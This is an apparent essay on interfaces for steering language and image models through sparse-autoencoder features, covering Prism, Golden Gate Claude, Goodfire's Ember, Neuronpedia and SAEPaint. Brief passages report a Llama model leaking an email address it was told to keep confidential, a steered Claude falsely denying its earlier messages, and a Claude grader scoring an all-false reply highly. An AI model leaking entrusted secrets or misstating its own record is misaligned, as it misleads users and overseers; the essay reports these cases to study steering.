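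Heatmaps need only the encoder, so they can't garble text as the nautical edits did. They can still miss relevant passages because of absorption. A reader with "water" switched on might see no colour on a passage about whaling if whaling has its own feature, and would have no reason to look there.

The other designs for reading and editing text were drawings or descriptions:

- A spectrogram, which in audio shows how strong each frequency is from moment to moment, would run down the edge of a phone screen beside a story. Each stripe would show a quality such as sentiment or narrative tension rising and falling. Lee drew a sketch.
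- A track view would borrow from music software, where each instrument has its own horizontal track. A writer could turn up the technical depth for a few sentences and bring it down again, as a producer does with a guitar. Lee illustrated this with a screenshot of a music program.
- "Semantic diffs" would show the effect of a control before the user commits to it. Hovering over "figurative language" would fan out alternative sentences like a hand of cards, or tint each word according to whether the edit would make it more or less likely. Lee made a mock-up of a toolbar with controls of this kind.

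The fanned-out cards look like the most useful of these designs because the labels are unreliable, and a user who can see five versions of a sentence doesn't have to trust the label on the slider. They are also the design a developer could now most easily copy with ordinary prompting, by asking a language model for five versions. Lee doesn't compare the two approaches in his essay.

Gytis Daujotas, who was building image tools from the same technique, had made an icon for each feature by applying it to a nearly blank picture. Lee thought browsing these icons was like inventing a new kind of word for visual patterns that existing words don't describe. This is the nearest his essay comes to the strange new representations the Distill authors hoped for. The icons work because people can grasp a picture's meaning at a glance, and Lee had no equivalent for text.

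Lee's second idea is a shared library of features. He wanted writers to exchange a narrative voice or a flavour of metaphor the way owners of the OP-1, a small synthesizer, swap sounds on a website and photographers sell one another filters. He pointed out that people already share prompts such as "explain this to me like Richard Feynman", and argued that features would combine more cleanly than instructions do, though his own stacked edit is poor evidence for that. Features are also harder to share than prompts, which can go into any chatbot, because a feature works only with the model and dictionary it came from.

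### A notebook made of concepts

Lee wrote up his July 2024 talk at a New York demo night as *A notebook for seeing with language models* (2024). The notebook treats a document as a collection of concepts rather than words. In Lee's example, someone types a thought about starting a community of researchers, and related papers, images and notes appear beside it. A sidebar lists the concepts in the thought. Hovering over one shows which documents share it, and selecting two, such as AI and large industrial research projects, finds the documents that combine them.

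The user can also group several concepts into a new one. Lee merged three concepts related to large-scale collaboration, named the result "collective creative project ideas", and plotted how common it was in his library over time. The font tool had let people define a control by dragging fonts into boxes, and grouping applies the same idea to concepts. Grouping is arguably the closest of Lee's designs to an interface primitive in the Distill sense, because a person could keep thinking with the new concept after closing the notebook.

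While preparing the talk, Lee compared this new concept with one for interviews with creative leaders such as film directors, and found an unexpected relationship between them in his own data. He thinks knowledge tools should produce surprises like this, and that most AI tools can't because they depend on the user asking a precise question. This is a good argument for handling concepts directly, since nobody can prompt for a connection they haven't thought of, but the only evidence for it is one example from the tool's designer. Lee made a scatter plot of the two concepts, but a dictionary of 8,000 features contains about 32 million pairs, and some of them will correlate by chance. Lee described the notebook as one of his "early design explorations", and his *Research* page calls it a "hypothetical tool".

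### Where the analogy with sound breaks down

*Synthesizer for thought* ends with an imagined history, told from the future, in which people have come to understand "the physics of ideas". The comparison to a synthesizer fits what the user does, which is to take something apart and put it back together differently, but it fits the physics much less well.

An engineer can express a short digital recording exactly as a sum of pure waves. The frequencies are fixed in advance, so the engineer only has to work out how much of each wave the recording contains, and any other engineer will get the same amounts. Over the length of the recording, the waves are also at right angles, meaning the dot product of any two is zero, so turning up one doesn't change the measured amounts of the others. Feature directions overlap, so turning up one feature can change the measured amounts of others, which is why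 Lee had to invent feature gradients.

The autoencoder learns its features during training, with no list set in advance, so they vary with the model, the data and the size of the dictionary. Lee's smallest model had a general feature for Christian themes and another for institutions such as the Catholic Church. His largest had separate features for apocalyptic themes, for interpreting Biblical verses, and for verses with and without their numbers, so a "Christianity" slider from the smallest model has no single counterpart in the largest.

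Larger teams had similar experiences. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, by 2024 and 2025 groups mapping the same model were reporting different results, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" might respond to any text that was loosely religious or awe-inspiring.

The assumption that a concept is a single direction may be wrong. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* describes a newer method from Goodfire, the block-sparse featurizer, that lets a feature have several dimensions. In a vision model, "rabbit" then takes up a small region, with the ears in one place and the face in another. If many concepts are like this, users would need a control more like a pad or a map than a slider.

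Lee's other favourite comparison, with colour, is easier to defend. A designer can describe the same colour by its red, green and blue or by its hue, saturation and lightness. Neither description is the true one, and people use whichever suits the job. So a good tool doesn't need a unique way of breaking things down, but its controls do need to stay the same long enough for people to learn them. A fixed formula converts between the two descriptions of a colour, but no such formula exists for two feature dictionaries. A developer could freeze one dictionary and let users learn it, though this would tie them to a model that soon becomes outdated.

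### Later work and other designers

Lee knew Prism was too small to test his designs properly. In June 2024 he planned to train autoencoders on Llama 3 and on larger embedding and image models because, he wrote in *Intelligence salad*, realistic prototypes would need feature libraries of that scale. In another issue of the newsletter, *Revival* (2024), he said he wanted to find better ways to present tens of thousands or even millions of features on a screen.

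Lee's *Research* page lists no successor to Prism. He left Notion that August and joined Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, partly to have more time for interpretability and interfaces. According to his AI Engineer speaker biography, *Linus Lee*, he now leads AI at the firm, advises the founders of companies it has invested in, and has worked on Puck, an internal assistant for navigating complex organisational information. His home page still lists interpretability and interfaces as his field, and in June 2026 he gave a talk on "notational intelligence", his term for the part that notations play in thinking.

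Lee's opinion of chat had shifted before Prism came out. In *Updates on 2024/5/17* (2024), he wrote that he used to regard chat as a primitive stage on the way to richer interfaces, but now expected the two to coexist. He had built himself an assistant that he reached by text message and that acted without asking permission. At first he checked its database after every request, but within a few hours he stopped. Carter and Nielsen would have called this cognitive outsourcing, and Lee was one of the most committed advocates of the alternative.

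Lee continued to argue for controls that people can manipulate directly, but now because they reward practice. In an August 2024 post on his blog (*Posts on thesephist*, 2025), he contrasted the guitar, which a person can spend a lifetime mastering, with the video game Guitar Hero, which nobody can play in a way its makers didn't intend. He likened simple image-prompting tools to Guitar Hero because prompts can only get so complex. If he is right, a study that gives people an hour with a slider and an hour with a chatbot will underrate the slider. But his claim about prompts depends on how well models follow long, detailed instructions, and they have become much better at that since he wrote the post.

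Lee wrote in *Revival* that a post by Matt Webb on the future of interacting with text captured much of what Lee had been working toward for three years. Nearly two years later, Benabdallah (2026), a researcher at the University of Washington, made a similar proposal in *Interpretative Interfaces* without drawing on Lee. Benabdallah wants scientists who read with the help of language models to be able to explore what happens inside the models. A reader would select a word, follow its position through the model's layers, and write notes on the steps that seem meaningful, as medieval readers did in the margins of manuscripts.

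Benabdallah rejects the notion of a physics of ideas, holding that any picture of a model's insides is already somebody's interpretation and that an interface should make this obvious. Benabdallah is assembling a "swatchbook" that shows the same layers as strata, constellations, translucent sheets and other forms, so that readers can see how the choice of picture affects what they notice. This approach fits what researchers have learned about feature dictionaries better than the synthesizer does. It also requires less of the technology, because the reader mainly traces and annotates, and a wrong annotation doesn't damage the text.

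A weakness of the plan is that Benabdallah plots a word's position on a flat screen using standard methods for reducing many dimensions to two. Lee had turned to sparse autoencoders because he found the results of such methods too opaque to work with. Users haven't yet been able to test whether this is a problem in practice. In March 2026 the prototype ran on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the designed screens were still separate from the software that reads the model. Workshops with scientists, teachers and artists were to follow.

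## Golden Gate Claude and the steering playgrounds for language models

Lee built Prism on a small model of his own and picked the examples he showed. In May 2024, a month before he published Prism, Anthropic let users of its chatbot talk to a full-sized commercial model with one feature turned up very high. Goodfire and Neuronpedia, a public website for studying features, have since given people controls for many thousands of features in open models. These demonstrations are in one respect better evidence than a developer's own prototype, because outsiders could enter any prompt and publish the output.

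### A bridge in every answer

Templeton and colleagues published their study of Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 May 2024. They trained the autoencoder only on text, but its Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to pictures of the bridge. When they gave the model the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Russian, Greek and several other languages, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

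These checks show what activates the feature. To test how it affects the model's output, the team clamped it at 10 times the highest value it had reached in ordinary text, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They ran a similar test on a feature that normally responds to code that adds numbers. They showed the model a short program that multiplies 1 by 2 and clamped the addition feature at five times its maximum. The model answered 3 and said that the program returns the sum of its inputs.

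The team guessed each feature's meaning only from the inputs that activate it. When they then switched the feature on where it had been off, the effect matched their guess. This is good evidence that the features cause behaviour rather than merely accompany it, because the model could have written so many other things that a match by coincidence is unlikely.

Two days after the study, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) announced a public version. Users clicked a bridge logo beside the chat window and then typed as usual. In Anthropic's examples, the model advises someone who asks how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and it writes a love story about a car that can't wait to cross it. The company stressed that it had only changed the activations, without adding a hidden instruction or retraining the model. It took the model offline after 24 hours. The announcement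 gives no clamp value, so the public version may have used a weaker setting than the study did.

Willison asked the model for names for a pet pelican and reported the results in *Golden Gate Claude*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement. The model first suggested "Golden Gate", for the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included wiping away any fog and keeping the bridge open to pedestrians.

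*golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024) gives the full text of a longer conversation, which is more informative than the jokes. The model opened by welcoming the user to the bridge, then denied being obsessed with the bridge or having mentioned it in its first message. The user proposed a game in which the model must not mention the bridge or San Francisco for ten replies, and the model agreed. When the user asked how it was doing, it avoided both names but wrote about low fog and marine winds. One question later, it promised to introduce itself "without mentioning the massive bridge this time". It lost three rounds and concluded that it should embrace the bridge.

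Anthropic called the edit "precise" and "surgical", which fairly describes where the company made the change, but the effects spread through everything the model wrote. An unedited chatbot of 2024 might also have made some of the errors in riceissa's conversation, such as the false statements about earlier messages, and there is no unedited conversation to compare. The game does suggest that clamping differs from prompting, because the clamp kept acting at every token even after the user asked the model in plain words to stop. A developer may want behaviour that no user can talk the model out of, but it will annoy a user who has changed their mind.

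Golden Gate Claude gave users only an on-off switch. They couldn't choose another feature, weaken the bridge feature to see when its effect faded, or set it to a negative value. They typed and read replies as with any chatbot, so in Shneiderman's terms they had nothing to manipulate. The demo showed vividly that a feature causes behaviour, but it didn't test a direct-manipulation interface.

The demonstration is also weak evidence of how well a typical feature works, because Anthropic chose a famous landmark with an unusually clear label from millions of features. People who later tried the same thing with the Eiffel Tower in a smaller open model found it harder than they had expected. The demonstration also left out the obvious comparison, a model with a written instruction to mention the bridge in every answer, which would presumably have produced many of the same jokes. Anthropic's *Evaluating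 feature steering* (October 2024) described the bridge experiment as qualitative and as the source of a hypothesis to test.

### Goodfire's Llama 3 preview

On 25 September 2024, Goodfire released a chat interface that let users change features themselves and see how the replies changed. The company argued that people had to use the technique to understand its strengths and weaknesses, and that most earlier work had appeared as papers or as catalogues of features to look at. The interface used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and an autoencoder that worked on the model's activations at layer 19 of 32.

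A chat window has no room for thousands of sliders, so the preview offered a short list of the features with the largest estimated effects on a token the model had produced. The estimate starts from the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to every possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. Goodfire measured how far the produced token was ahead of the rest:

*lead = logit of the produced token − average logit of all tokens*

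The subtraction corrects for features that raise the logits of many tokens at once. If a feature adds 2 to every logit, the lead stays the same and the feature doesn't make the list. The list uses the lead rather than probability, the more obvious measure, because a token also becomes more probable when the logits of other tokens fall. A list based on probability would have mixed features that favour the token with features that suppress other tokens, which Goodfire found confusing.

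The program then works out how fast the lead would grow if a feature's value rose slightly at a given token. This rate is called a gradient, and the program computes it for every feature at every token of the conversation so far. A feature's total determines its place on the list:

*influence of feature i = gᵢ(1) + gᵢ(2) + … + gᵢ(T)*

Here *gᵢ(t)* is the gradient for feature *i* at token *t*, and *T* is the number of tokens.

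In a three-token conversation, for example, a "formal tone" feature might have gradients of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and a "greetings" feature 0.5, −0.4 and 0. The totals are 0.6 and 0.1, so formal tone ranks first. Ranking features by their largest single gradient would put greetings first, but Goodfire found this method much less reliable. This is probably because a slider acts on its feature throughout the conversation, so a change that helps at one token and hurts at another mostly cancels out.

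However, a gradient describes the effect of a small change, and people often make large changes with a slider. It also applies to a single token, while the user probably cares about the whole reply. So the list contained good candidates to try, but users couldn't be sure what any of them would do.

Goodfire limited its sliders to the observed maximum in either direction, so they could not have reached the 10 times maximum used in Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge experiment.

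Goodfire also reported that, of the many features it tried, some steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. It conjectured that the model builds up some concepts over several layers. The autoencoder at layer 19 would then capture only the part of the concept that exists by that point, and later layers would add the rest regardless of the slider. If this is right, better labels won't solve the problem, because the label on an ineffective slider could already be correct about when the feature is active.

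Suppressing a behaviour often took several sliders, partly because of the duplicate "echo" features. Goodfire also suspected self-repair, in which later layers restore a removed feature but amplify an added one. A user who wanted fewer apologies might therefore have to find and turn down three or four features.

These observations are stronger evidence than a showcase of good results, because Goodfire had no commercial reason to advertise controls that didn't work. But they are impressions, and Goodfire didn't report how many features it tried or what share failed.

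Some concepts had no slider because Goodfire removed features it considered harmful. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, which describes the company's next autoencoders, puts the share removed at about 30% of features for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, counting dead features.

### Ember and the return of typing

In December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, a service that gave programmers and users of its web playground access to features in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. (Goodfire has since withdrawn both Ember and the preview.) The company acknowledged that in a model as large as the 70B, finding the right features at the right strength was "a challenge". Goodfire's *Quickstart*, a guide for new users, lists three ways to do this.

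**Feature search** compares a phrase such as "formal writing style" with the features' labels and returns the best matches, according to Goodfire's *Accessing Features*. A search for "formal" can therefore miss a feature that sets the tone of a reply if the feature's label mentions only punctuation, as some of Goodfire's earlier labels did.

Ember's **contrastive search** took two sets of conversations, such as one with ordinary replies and one where the assistant talked like a sailor, and returned the features that distinguished them. The user defined the quality by example, as in the font tool, but Ember selected existing features with readable labels instead of creating a new direction.

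**Auto Steer** needs only a written request, such as "be funny". *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) describes what happened next:

1. The program generates examples that show the requested behaviour and examples that don't.
2. It finds the features that distinguish the two groups.
3. It searches for the best value for each of these features.
4. It returns a short list of features and values, which the user can apply to the model.

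Auto Steer solves the search problem by giving up much of what made sliders attractive. The user types a request and reads the result, just as with a prompt. In the terms of Hutchins and colleagues, Ember had put an intermediary back between the user and what the user wanted to handle. Only the list of features still offers direct manipulation. A user can see which features the program chose and adjust them one at a time, which isn't possible with a prompt's effects inside the model.

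Ember could also make one feature depend on another. In Goodfire's tutorial *Advanced Functionality*, the pirate feature turns on only if a whale feature has risen above 0.1. The model gives an ordinary answer about squids, but its answer about whales begins "Whales, matey!" Prompting the model to talk like a pirate whenever whales come up might well have the same effect. The feature version lets the user set a numerical threshold, and it could detect passages about whales that never use the word.

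A user could also start from the model's reply. Bissell (2025) demonstrated this live for Goodfire in *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, a talk for software engineers. Bissell gave a Llama model an email address and told it never to reveal the address. The model agreed, then revealed it as soon as Bissell asked. When Bissell clicked on the word "confidential" in the conversation, Ember listed features for professionalism, taking matters seriously and sensitive information. Bissell raised the last of these by about 60%, and the model refused on the next attempt.

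This approach is attractive because users can look through the features behind a word the model has just produced, without having to guess what a feature's label might say. But the demonstration is weak evidence that the fix works. Chatbot replies vary between runs, so the model might have refused the second time anyway. A hundred runs with the slider up and a hundred with it down would show whether the slider caused the refusal, and whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

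Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (November 2024) made the company's general case for sliders. It argued that prompting is discrete, because a developer either tells the model to be concise or doesn't, while a feature's strength can be adjusted continuously. To illustrate this, Goodfire plotted average reply length against the strength of a conciseness feature. The company also imagined applications that let each customer set the level of technical detail.

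Prompts can also specify amounts, which weakens this argument for the slider. For example, people can ask for a reply of fifty words, or for one slightly shorter than the last. The better argument is that recognising the right version is easier than describing it. But this helps only if the output changes gradually as the slider moves, and a continuous control doesn't guarantee that.

### Neuronpedia's steering page

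Neuronpedia's playground is still open. Its documentation, *Steering*, compares the playground to Golden Gate Claude, except that users can pick any feature on the site. They can steer only models that the site can run. In June 2026 Neuronpedia offered a search over more than 50 million features and other directions across all its models.

A user selects a model, then loads a preset or searches for features by description. Each chosen feature gets a slider that strengthens it on one side of zero and suppresses it on the other. When the user sends a message, the unedited model's reply appears on the left and the steered model's reply on the right. A button saves the conversation and creates a link to it.

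The best part of Neuronpedia's design is that it shows the ordinary model's reply as well as the steered one, so users don't have to imagine it as Golden Gate Claude's users did. Some differences between the two replies may be due to chance, because the model normally picks its words with some randomness. A setting on the page removes the randomness by always choosing the most likely token, but users have to know to look for it.

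Neuronpedia's page has sliders, but it falls short of direct manipulation because nothing visible happens when the user moves one. To see the effect, the user has to send a message, wait for both replies and compare them, then repeat the process for each new setting. Shneiderman's house-hunters could see the results change as they dragged.

The advanced settings include three ways of making the edit. They can be compared on the toy case of a layer with activations (4, 4, 1) and a "skiing" direction of (1, 0, 0), with the strength at 3:

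- **Simple additive**, the default, is plain addition and gives (7, 4, 1) as before.
- **Orthogonal decomposition** splits the activations into the part that lies along the direction, (4, 0, 0), and the rest, (0, 4, 1). It multiplies the first part by 3 and leaves the rest alone, which gives (12, 4, 1). A strength of 0 would erase whatever lies along the direction.
- **Projection cap** doesn't let the activations go further than 3 along the direction. It gives (3, 4, 1), and it would do nothing to activations that were already below 3.

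The same number can strengthen skiing a little, strengthen it a lot, or weaken it, depending on the method. Neuronpedia and Anthropic also built a demonstration that uses the cap to keep a 70-billion-parameter Llama model within its usual assistant persona. Neuronpedia says the capped model is less likely to flatter users or produce harmful replies. This cap is arguably a better use of steering than a slider, because a developer can set it once and it doesn't change most conversations.

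Other playgrounds are easier for beginners. In an interactive essay from Google's PAIR research group, readers press buttons to swap the feature that steers a model, with cats as the first example. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) is a beginner's tour of a small Gemma model on Neuronpedia's site. Tours like these are good for teaching people what a feature is, and it matters little for that purpose that the examples are preselected.

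Selected examples are more of a problem when they serve as evidence that steering works, because people save and share the conversations that amused or impressed them, and presets contain the features that somebody got to work. A great advantage of an open playground over a showcase is that sceptics can use it too. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used Neuronpedia's collection of autoencoders and labels for Llama 3.1 8B to repeat some of Anthropic's results. A coffee feature behaved much as the bridge feature had. With its strength at 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. They then looked for failures and easily found some.

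### One session, from search to output

Suppose a user of Ember wants Llama 3 8B to talk like a pirate. Goodfire's *Advanced Functionality* tutorial sets feature values in code, while a playground user would set them with a slider, but both methods involve the same choices.

The user searches for "talk like a pirate" and gets five labels:

- "The model should roleplay as a pirate"
- "Pirate-related language and themes"
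- "Pirate characters and themes in fiction and role-playing games"
- "Mentions of rum, especially in pirate or cocktail contexts"
- "The model's turn to speak while roleplaying as an expert"

The user has to guess which feature will change how the model talks. The first label looks best, but a feature that responds to pirate role-play might only make the model discuss pirates in ordinary English. In its own example, Goodfire used the feature for pirate characters in fiction and games, and it worked, but the user could not have predicted that from the label.

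A pirate is an easy case, since any of the first three features might do, but coffee is harder. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B with "coffee" in their labels, including five in layer 18 alone. Words chosen to fit only one of those five labels failed to distinguish the features. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but steered the model in different ways. One of them responded to the letters "coff", so turning it down made the model write "casket" where it would have written "coffin". Ronge and colleagues don't present these cases as representative, but the cases show that labels may give someone no basis for choosing between features.

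In the pirate session, the user must next choose between two modes. "Pinning" clamps the feature at a set value. "Nudging" biases the model towards the feature and, according to the tutorial, amplifies it where it is already present. In the tutorial's example, the pirate feature is nudged and the model answers "Hello. How are you?" in full pirate dialect, though the message doesn't mention pirates. Unless the feature was already faintly active, nudging does more than the description suggests. The user again has to guess which mode to use, or try both.

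The user then has to choose a steering strength. The tutorial uses 0.6 without explaining why. Experience with another tool doesn't help, because Neuronpedia's documentation suggests a default of 44 for a dinosaur vector in a Gemma model. Increasing the strength also doesn't always intensify the same effect. Ronge and colleagues turned up the only tennis feature in one layer and had the model complete "My favorite sport is". The answer was baseball without steering, soccer at a strength of 1, and tennis only at 2. A user who had stopped at 1 would reasonably have concluded that the label was wrong.

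At a strength of 0.6, the steering works, and the model replies "Ahoy matey!", says it is doing well and calls itself a helpful assistant ready to sail the high seas. But the user would probably have got much the same reply by typing "talk like a pirate" into the chat box, without having to find a feature or choose a mode and strength. A slider has to offer something more to be worth the trouble, such as a partly pirate-like style that the user couldn't easily describe.

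Goodfire tested intermediate steering strengths on Llama 3.3 70B by asking about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a pirate feature. The reply had a few touches of pirate speech at a strength of 0.4, and its whole style changed at about 0.5. The partial effect therefore appeared in a narrow range, which may well vary with the question.

Finally, the user has to guess what else steering has changed. A greeting contains no facts, so it can't show whether steering has made the model less accurate. In the Andromeda replies, the galaxy's size was wrong at 0.6, though most other facts were still right. At 1.0, many facts were wrong, and the astronomical figures were far too small and given in knots and other nautical units. By 1.4, every factual claim was false. Goodfire had asked Claude to rate the replies for coherence and pirate style, and Claude still gave the reply at 1.4 a high score.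 A user who wanted pirate style and knew no astronomy would probably have liked it too.

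## Image tools that let users paint with internal features

When users strengthen a feature in an image generator, they can usually see right away what else has changed, without specialist knowledge. Some image tools also let users paint a feature onto one part of the picture with a brush and then drag it somewhere else. Painting and dragging features is closer to what Shneiderman meant by direct manipulation than anything in the text playgrounds.

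### Choosing concepts from a palette

In 2024 Gytis Daujotas trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into embeddings in a shared space. Many image generators use CLIP to turn the user's prompt into an embedding, then generate a picture to match it. Daujotas wanted users to pick concepts directly, as a painter picks colours from a palette, because similar prompts often gave different pictures and some visual ideas were hard to put into words.

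Each image embedding had 1,280 numbers, and Daujotas's dictionary had 81,920 features, about a quarter of them dead. An average image activated around 60 features, too many to adjust one at a time. Several usually concerned the same subject, such as a cat, with each adding some nuance. A sparser autoencoder would have given fewer, more general features but lost visual detail, so Daujotas kept the detailed features and had a program group those active in an image by similar direction. The program tried different numbers of groups and chose the largest at which every group still had a reasonable share of the total activation. This worked because a feature's activation was a fair guide to its visual importance. Turning down a fog feature thinned the fog, and turning down an animal feature shrank the animal until it disappeared.

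To make an icon for a feature, Daujotas took a neutral picture, cut its feature values to a fifth, added the new feature at a fixed strength and generated an image from the result. The neutral picture gave the new feature something to act on, and cutting the picture's values kept them from hiding the new feature's effect.

These icons remove one of the guesses that made the pirate session awkward, because each one shows what its feature does. An icon can also be accurate when the feature's name is wrong. Daujotas had called the big cat in the demo a tiger, but a reader pointed out that it was a leopard, since the cats that came out were spotted or black and never striped. Anyone choosing by icon would have got the animal they expected.

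Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, asked how the features compared with the latents of a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator. A GAN draws a picture in a single pass from a list of typically 64 to 512 numbers. People can find the numbers for an existing picture, work out what each one means and put a slider on it, and Gwern thought that newer generators had only clumsy and compute-heavy equivalents. But a list this short has no room for rare yes-or-no features, so the GAN has to represent them through complicated combinations of several numbers, which are hard to interpret or control. A dictionary of 80,000 features can give a rare feature its own slider. Daujotas hadn't worked with GANs and had no answer, so it remains unclear how much precision is lost with the larger dictionary.

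One CLIP embedding describes the whole picture, so a user can ask for more fog but can't say where it should go.

### Putting a feature in one place

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, got around this by training autoencoders on activations inside the generator, SDXL Turbo. SDXL Turbo is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. It is fast because it needs only one to four steps. Inside the model, the picture is a grid of 16 by 16 patches, each with its own list of 1,280 numbers, so a feature can be on in one corner and off in another.

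Eleven blocks of the network take in information from the prompt. Surkov and colleagues chose the four that affected the picture most and trained an autoencoder with 5,120 features on each. The blocks turned out to have different jobs:

- **down.2.1** sets the composition. Its features correspond to things such as a tuxedo, a party or a kitchen interior.
- **up.0.0** adds local details, such as collars, the buttons on a suit or an animal's lower jaw.
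- **up.0.1** fills in colour, texture and style, such as tiger stripes or the fall of light.
- **mid.0** is harder to interpret. Its features seem to be more abstract, and changing them has subtle effects.

Users of image generators already knew about the composition and style blocks, but the autoencoders made it possible to adjust single features within them. In an app called SAEPaint, the user picks a feature, paints over part of the picture and sets a strength. The program then changes each patch:

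*new activations = old activations + (strength × mask × feature direction)*

The mask is 1 where the user has painted and 0 elsewhere, so the feature is added as in the language models, but only in the painted area. Surkov and colleagues painted a tiger-texture feature onto a pirate's face, and onto a cat everywhere but the ears. Edits in the detail and style blocks mostly affected the area where the feature was active, while edits in the composition block spread more into the rest of the picture.

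Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o label the features of the composition block only, because its labels for the other blocks weren't good enough. To check whether the labels described the features' effects, they activated each feature on its own with an empty prompt and used CLIP to score how well the picture matched the label. The average score was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for pictures that normally activate the feature and 0.12 for random pictures. This is encouraging because GPT-4o had seen only what activates each feature, not what the feature draws. The reverse check went less well. When the researchers generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest to each label, the feature activated somewhere in only 60% of them on average, compared with 6% for random prompts.

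### Turning a bunny into a pig

Surkov and colleagues also tested whether features could carry a visual quality from one picture to another. They started with pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same sentence with a pig. The procedure was as follows:

1. Generate both pictures from the same random noise.
2. Have a segmentation program outline the bunny and the pig.
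3. Rank the features by how much more active they are inside the pig's outline than inside the bunny's.
4. Generate the bunny picture again, adding features from the top of the list and subtracting features from the bottom.

The team measured how much the new picture differed from the original and how well it matched the pig prompt. A precise edit improves the match a lot while changing the picture little. The test covered 296 examples across nine kinds of edit, after the team discarded pairs in which something was missing from a picture or the outlines were wrong.

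Features worked better than individual neurons or copied raw activations for every kind of edit except deleting an object, which was one of nine tested. In a typical failed deletion, a laptop disappeared from in front of a lion and reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

Surkov and colleagues' method had a modest advantage over copying raw activations, a simple method they called "highly effective", and came to resemble it as they transferred more features. The features add the option of transferring only part of the difference between two pictures. The program in the experiment also had a large advantage over an ordinary user, because it found the right features by looking at a finished picture of the pig, while someone at a canvas usually doesn't have a finished picture of what they want.

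Most of the useful features for changing colour, material, background and style came from the style block, and most of those for other edits came from the detail block. The composition block supplied few, which surprised the researchers because it had strong effects in their app. This is probably because the paired pictures mostly had the same composition to begin with, whereas someone starting from a blank canvas has to settle the composition first.

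### Paint With Ember

Goodfire built its image editor, Paint With Ember, on the composition block of SDXL Turbo and released it to the public in 2025. The editor mostly replaced the prompt box with a canvas where users could paint, drag and erase concepts. SDXL Turbo was fast enough to update the picture almost in real time.

Goodfire trained its own autoencoder with 10,240 features, of which about 10 are active per patch on average, though the number can be higher for complicated patches and lower for plain ones. Hundreds of features are active across a picture's 256 patches, so the program combines them into what Goodfire calls factors to give users a manageable number. A factor is a weighted group of features that tend to occur in the same places, such as those that make up a dog. Goodfire found that three to eight factors usually divided a picture most intuitively.

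The bundling method is non-negative matrix factorisation. The program writes the feature values in a large table, *A*, with a row for each patch and a column for each feature. It then looks for two much smaller tables, with no negative numbers in them, whose product is as close to *A* as possible. With three factors, the sizes are:

*A (256 × 10,240) ≈ W (256 × 3) × H (3 × 10,240)*

*W* gives the strength of each factor in each patch, which shows where things are, and *H* gives the weight of each feature in each factor, which shows what they are. The two small tables have 31,488 entries together, compared with more than 2.6 million in the large one. Because no entry is negative, factors can only add to one another, which encourages the method to divide the picture into parts.

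One of Goodfire's pictures splits into background trees, a galloping horse and a grassy field. Suppose, with invented numbers and only four of the features, that *H* looks like this:

| Factor | foliage | horse | running | grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trees | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| horse | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| field | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Take a patch at the horse's legs where *W* gives the trees a strength of 0, the horse 2 and the field 0.5. Its feature values are twice the horse row plus half the field row, which makes foliage 0.5, horse 6, running 4 and grass 2. A patch of open field with strengths of 0, 0 and 1 has foliage 1 and grass 4. The tools in the app then do the following:

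| Action | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the horse onto the field patch at strength 2 | One entry in *W*, from 0 to 2 | The field patch gains horse 6 and running 4 |
| Erase the horse from the leg patch | One entry in *W*, from 2 to 0 | Only foliage 0.5 and grass 2 remain there |
| Drag the horse from the leg patch to the field patch | Both of these entries in *W* | The leg patch loses the horse and the field patch gains it |
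| Strengthen the horse by half everywhere | The whole horse column of *W* | The leg patch has horse 9 and running 6 |
| Take "running" out of the horse factor | One entry in *H*, from 2 to 0 | Every patch with horse in it loses its running value |

A real brushstroke covers many patches, but the arithmetic is the same. The first four actions change where the horse is or how strongly it appears, and the last changes what kind of horse it is. Goodfire used reweighting to make a boat less like a sailboat and more like a ship with large sails.

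The decoder turns the new feature values back into activations, and the rest of SDXL Turbo generates the picture from them. When a user removes a horse this way, the model fills the space with something that fits what remains, so the user doesn't have to fill a hole as they would after cutting the horse out of a photograph. The 2017 font tool made a similar adjustment when it moved the crossbar of a bold A.

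The brush is coarse. In a picture 512 pixels wide, each patch covers 32 by 32 pixels, so users can choose roughly where a horse should stand but can't draw the line of its back. The program also works out the factors afresh for each picture, although the features stay the same. A user can take a dog from one picture into another, but the next dog the program finds may be a somewhat different bundle of features. This matters if Lee is right that a good control rewards practice, because users can't get to know a control that changes with every picture.

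### Actions, borders and a cat's head

Some of the features Goodfire found correspond to actions rather than objects. They include features for an animal opening its mouth, for putting hands to the face in distress, for hugging and for squaring up to fight. When a user paints the fighting feature between two animals, they turn to face each other and bare their teeth. The distress feature makes a monkey look upset and raise its own paws to its face, rather than giving it human hands. It makes a figure from the video game Minecraft do the same with its block-shaped arms.

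The controls for emotions and interactions, such as distress and hostility, are the most interesting in Goodfire's app. A conventional image editor can copy a pair of hands but has no brush for distress, and this brush adapts to whichever body the user paints it on. Painting hostility between two figures is arguably an interface primitive in Carter and Nielsen's sense. But people can easily describe fighting or hugging in a prompt, so the features only give them a new way to apply familiar ideas. Goodfire chose these examples from more than 10,000 features and doesn't report how often they work.

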